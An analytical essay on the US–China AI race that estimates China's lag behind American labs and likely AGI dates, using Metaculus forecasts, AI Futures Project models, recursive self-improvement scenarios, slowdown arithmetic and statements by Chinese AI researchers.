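According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Metaculus's general median was February 2033 on 4 September, the day after OpenAI began releasing Astra. In under eight weeks it moved 27 months earlier, a shift nearly four times China's average lag. Any date for China calculated from Metaculus would have moved by the same amount, with no news from China. The forecast range is also wide, with the middle half of the October forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036.

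The AI Futures Project's simplest model shows how a small disagreement about the present becomes a large one about the date. It starts from coding uplift, the number of times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

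Here u is today's uplift and U is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives. In August, Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and a doubling time of five months. The excess (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

The weak point is u, the uplift. Anthropic employees surveyed in April put their own uplift at 4, which gives a wait of only 13 months. A study by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found an uplift as low as 1.04, which gives a wait of more than three and a half years. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, because METR thinks its study missed people who expected AI to help them. The Anthropic employees' figure may well be too high, since they work for an AI company.

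The group's other two methods, based on revenue and on METR's time horizons, gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they concede they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

The expert panel's forecasts were probably too slow, at least in the near term. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 an AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks around 2030. If task length doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, it would go from three hours to eight in under six months. Software is only one occupation, and an AI that beats top professionals in every occupation could still be decades away. But the panel's forecast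 of 2050 for such an AI looks late, given that its forecast for the end of 2026 had almost come true by May.

### A fixed lag or a fixed gap

Adding seven months to a date in 2030 assumes that the lag will be the same then, which it may not be. The frontier has recently advanced about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If progress speeds up, the lag can stay at seven months only if the gap in points widens.

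| Speed of the frontier | Gap if the lag stays at 7 months | Lag if the gap stays at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 8 points | 7 months |
| 28 points a year | 16 points | 3½ months |
| 56 points a year | 33 points | Under 2 months |

Epoch's history fits a fixed gap in points slightly better than a fixed lag in months. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when the frontier was rising by about 6 points a year, so the gap was 7 points. At the frontier's later, faster pace, the average lag of seven months equals a gap of 8 points. This is weak evidence because it compares the widest lag on record with an average.

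If chips are what hold China back, there is reason to expect a fixed gap in capability. The AI Futures Project's model adds the same number of points to a system's score each time effective compute grows tenfold. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute would then always trail by the same number of points, and it would cover those points sooner as progress sped up. But a follower also has to collect data, train a model and test it before release, which takes months however fast the frontier is moving. So the lag could shrink for a while and then level off at a few months, after which faster progress would widen the gap in points.

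The size of the lag has little effect on the forecast date of China's AGI. Halving it brings the date forward by three or four months, in a forecast whose middle half spans more than eight years. The lag matters a great deal for the balance of power, because seven months is a much larger gap in capability when the leader is advancing very fast than when it is advancing slowly.

### Self-improvement and the follower

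Recursive self-improvement might make a short lead permanent, but the country behind may be able to automate its research in the same way a few months later.

Suppose American companies get an automated coder in month 0 and China gets one in month 7. Suppose also that AGI is another 24 months away at the old pace of research. The table shows what happens if automation multiplies the speed of research from then on.

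| American speed-up | Chinese speed-up | US reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| 4 times | 4 times | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 months |
| 4 times | 2 times | Month 6 | Month 19 | 13 months |
| 4 times | None | Month 6 | Month 31 | 25 months |

When both countries speed up equally, the lag in the second row is still seven months, because China follows the same path later. But the gap in ability changes along the way. In month 6, the American systems have done 24 months' worth of research since the automated coder, while China is still a month away from having one. By the old measure, America is 25 months ahead. If a lead that size lets a country disable its rival's programme, or settles the contest some other way, a seven-month lag is enough to decide the outcome.

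The lag in dates grows only if China gains less from automating AI research than the leader does. That is likely, because automated researchers run on chips and China has far fewer of them. In August the AI Futures Project also changed its model to reflect that software improvements need training runs before they help, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Training runs need chips too, so this requirement probably slows a country short of compute more than it slows the leader.

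Forecasters are unsure whether such a takeoff would be shorter than China's lag. Metaculus users' median forecast for the time from a weakly general AI to the first superintelligent one is 28 months. But they give a one-in-four chance that it takes less than about eight and a half months, in which case superintelligence would arrive by about the time China matched the weaker system. Kritik Bakış' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader disagreement between those who expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly and those who expect catching up to become slower and costlier.

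### What could close the gap

Theft would change the table most. If spies copied the automated coder in month 1 and China could use it as well as its owners, China would reach AGI in month 7 instead of month 13, one month after the United States. If China's chips allowed only a twofold speed-up, it would reach AGI in month 13, seven months after the United States, even though the theft had given it the coder six months early. In August the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't yet earned a security rating for protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, who are easier to stop than a government's spies.

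Both sides learn from published research, so it shortens the lag only if the leaders reveal more than they learn from others. At present they reveal little about their best models. If an American company published the weights of its strongest system, it would immediately remove most of the lag, to the extent that China had the chips to run the system.

The gap could also close because the leaders slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have, he wrote in a passage Qian quotes. If they slow by more than that lead allows, he wrote, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

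The limit is easy to calculate if China keeps its present pace. With a lead of L months and American companies working at a share f of their former speed, China draws level after:

L / (1 − f) months

| American pace | China draws level, from 7 months behind |
|---|---|
| 80% of the former pace | After 35 months |
| 50% | After 14 months |
| Full stop | After 7 months |

In every row, American companies have given up exactly seven months of progress by the time China catches up. A slowdown can use up the lead gradually or all at once, but it can't make it larger. This is the reason for Amodei's second point, that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to pace development.

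The table probably exaggerates how fast China would arrive. Chinese companies have kept up partly by learning from American models, and a slower frontier gives them less to learn from. They have also never led in general ability, so they might draw level and then slow down themselves. Qian objects that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. When she asked people on a visit to Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Her criticism of how others use Amodei's argument is fair, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, and a government planning a slowdown would still need to estimate L.

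Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the US lead to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. The full report, from the American think tank IFP, also recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. It notes that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

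Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies would disclose nearly everything except their models' weights. If both countries halved their speed, the 8-point gap would stay the same, but the lag would double to 14 months. AGI would come later everywhere, and the date would depend more on politicians than on any trend line. The AI Futures Project's own forecasts now exclude this possibility because they assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

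Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that Beijing defended its pace of AI development in September, while Americans debated whether AI could end humanity, and that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories regarded the apocalypse as a first-world problem. However, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI brings threats, including to Communist Party rule. That might eventually give the party its own reason to slow down.

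China also hasn't sped up as Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected. In their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the Chinese state merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and makes compute a top priority. In August they wrote that this seemed not to have happened, though they aren't China specialists. The scenario's estimate that China would be about six months behind held up well.

### What Chinese researchers expect

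Some of the best-informed judgements on China come from AGI-Next, a summit that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, convened at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026. Alibaba's Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, said there that the chance was below 20 percent that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. DonanımHaber's *Çin’den itiraf*, a Turkish account of the panel, adds that he thought even this figure quite optimistic. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports his estimate that American laboratories have ten to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

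Tang was more pessimistic about whether the gap was closing. He said it might be growing, because American companies have many unreleased models, which comparisons with China's open models leave out. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* quotes him more cautiously, as saying that the gap "may not have narrowed". He also suggested that the next phase would reward "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence from each unit of resources, which would suit a company short of chips.

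Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, thought that the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years if demanding conditions were met. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that he saw the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical hurdle, and the Turkish account adds weak demand from businesses and too little money for basic research. In ChinaTalk's translation of the event, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), one panellist described a difference in attitudes to risk, saying that rich buyers elsewhere had put up with early electric cars whose roofs leaked, while rich Chinese would have preferred something safe.

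Lin and Yao disagree less than the headlines implied. Yao said a Chinese company could take the lead if several obstacles went away, and Lin estimated the chance that one would. Neither was forecasting AGI, which could arrive at a different time. A Chinese company could overtake OpenAI in 2030 with a model that falls well short of the stricter definitions of AGI, or AGI could arrive in America in 2028, before the period Lin's estimate covers has ended. However, that estimate's window of 2029 to 2031 includes Metaculus's median date for general AI, so the leader in those years might well be the first to reach general AI as Metaculus defines it.

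Events in the rest of 2026 fit Tang's view better than Yao's. Kimi K3 soon slipped down the rankings, the American lead on Artificial Analysis's index seems to have widened in the autumn, and American companies did turn out to be holding back strong models. Mint reported in September that researchers in Chinese laboratories still said they trailed by months or more.

### Who forecasters think will be first

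Public forecasting questions reveal little about which country will reach AGI first. The closest is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which is about companies. In an early tally from 2025, 61 forecasters gave Google's parent company Alphabet a 34.6 percent chance, OpenAI 21.2 and Anthropic 18.2. That left 26 percent for all other developers, including every Chinese one. China's share must have been smaller than that, since the remainder also covers xAI and Meta. The group was small and the tally is old, but its result is consistent with Lin's.

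Metaculus users also give an 11 percent chance that a government project will develop the first AGI. That figure covers every government, so a Chinese state programme would account for only part of the 11 percent.

Other questions are less relevant than they appear because of their resolution rules. A market copied by Mantic is about whether China or the United States will announce AGI first, but it pays out if either does so by the end of 2030, so its price doesn't show which country traders expect to be first. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has* (2025) covered declarations made by July 2026. A Chinese official's formal statement that DeepSeek had created AGI would have counted, even if no expert agreed. RAND told forecasters to consider the political incentives for making such a claim.

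State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* makes a narrower forecast that is easier to check. It predicts that a Chinese laboratory will take first place on a major leaderboard of general ability. When the page was last updated, Chinese models had reached the top five on Arena, but none had taken and held the top spot. If the prediction came true, it would be evidence about China's lag, not about how far China is from AGI.

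### Who gains from the claims

American politicians have claimed both that China is losing and that it is about to win. In September, Donald Trump posted "We are leading China, and all others" while complaining about opposition to AI and data centres. In June his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the US as a superhero and China as a supervillain. A president who wants credit has reason to stress the US lead, and officials who want controls or money can use the same evaluation to stress how fragile that lead is.

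Companies have similar reasons. Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The chip counts support this claim. But controls on China's access to chips also hold back Anthropic's competitors. A company can also use warnings of a close race to promote its own products and to oppose rules that would slow only that company.

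In China the incentives depend on the audience. The state newspaper China Daily called the 3 percent gap in October the lowest on record, which suits a government that wants its technology to look competitive under sanctions. Executives at AGI-Next had reason to sound modest, since they could use a chip shortage to excuse falling behind and to argue for more state support. But they also had reason to sound confident, because Z.ai and MiniMax had just raised over a billion dollars combined in Hong Kong, and MiniMax's shares had doubled on their first day. Tang's warning that the gap might be growing deserves more weight because it came within days of his own company's listing, when new shareholders would have preferred to hear the opposite.
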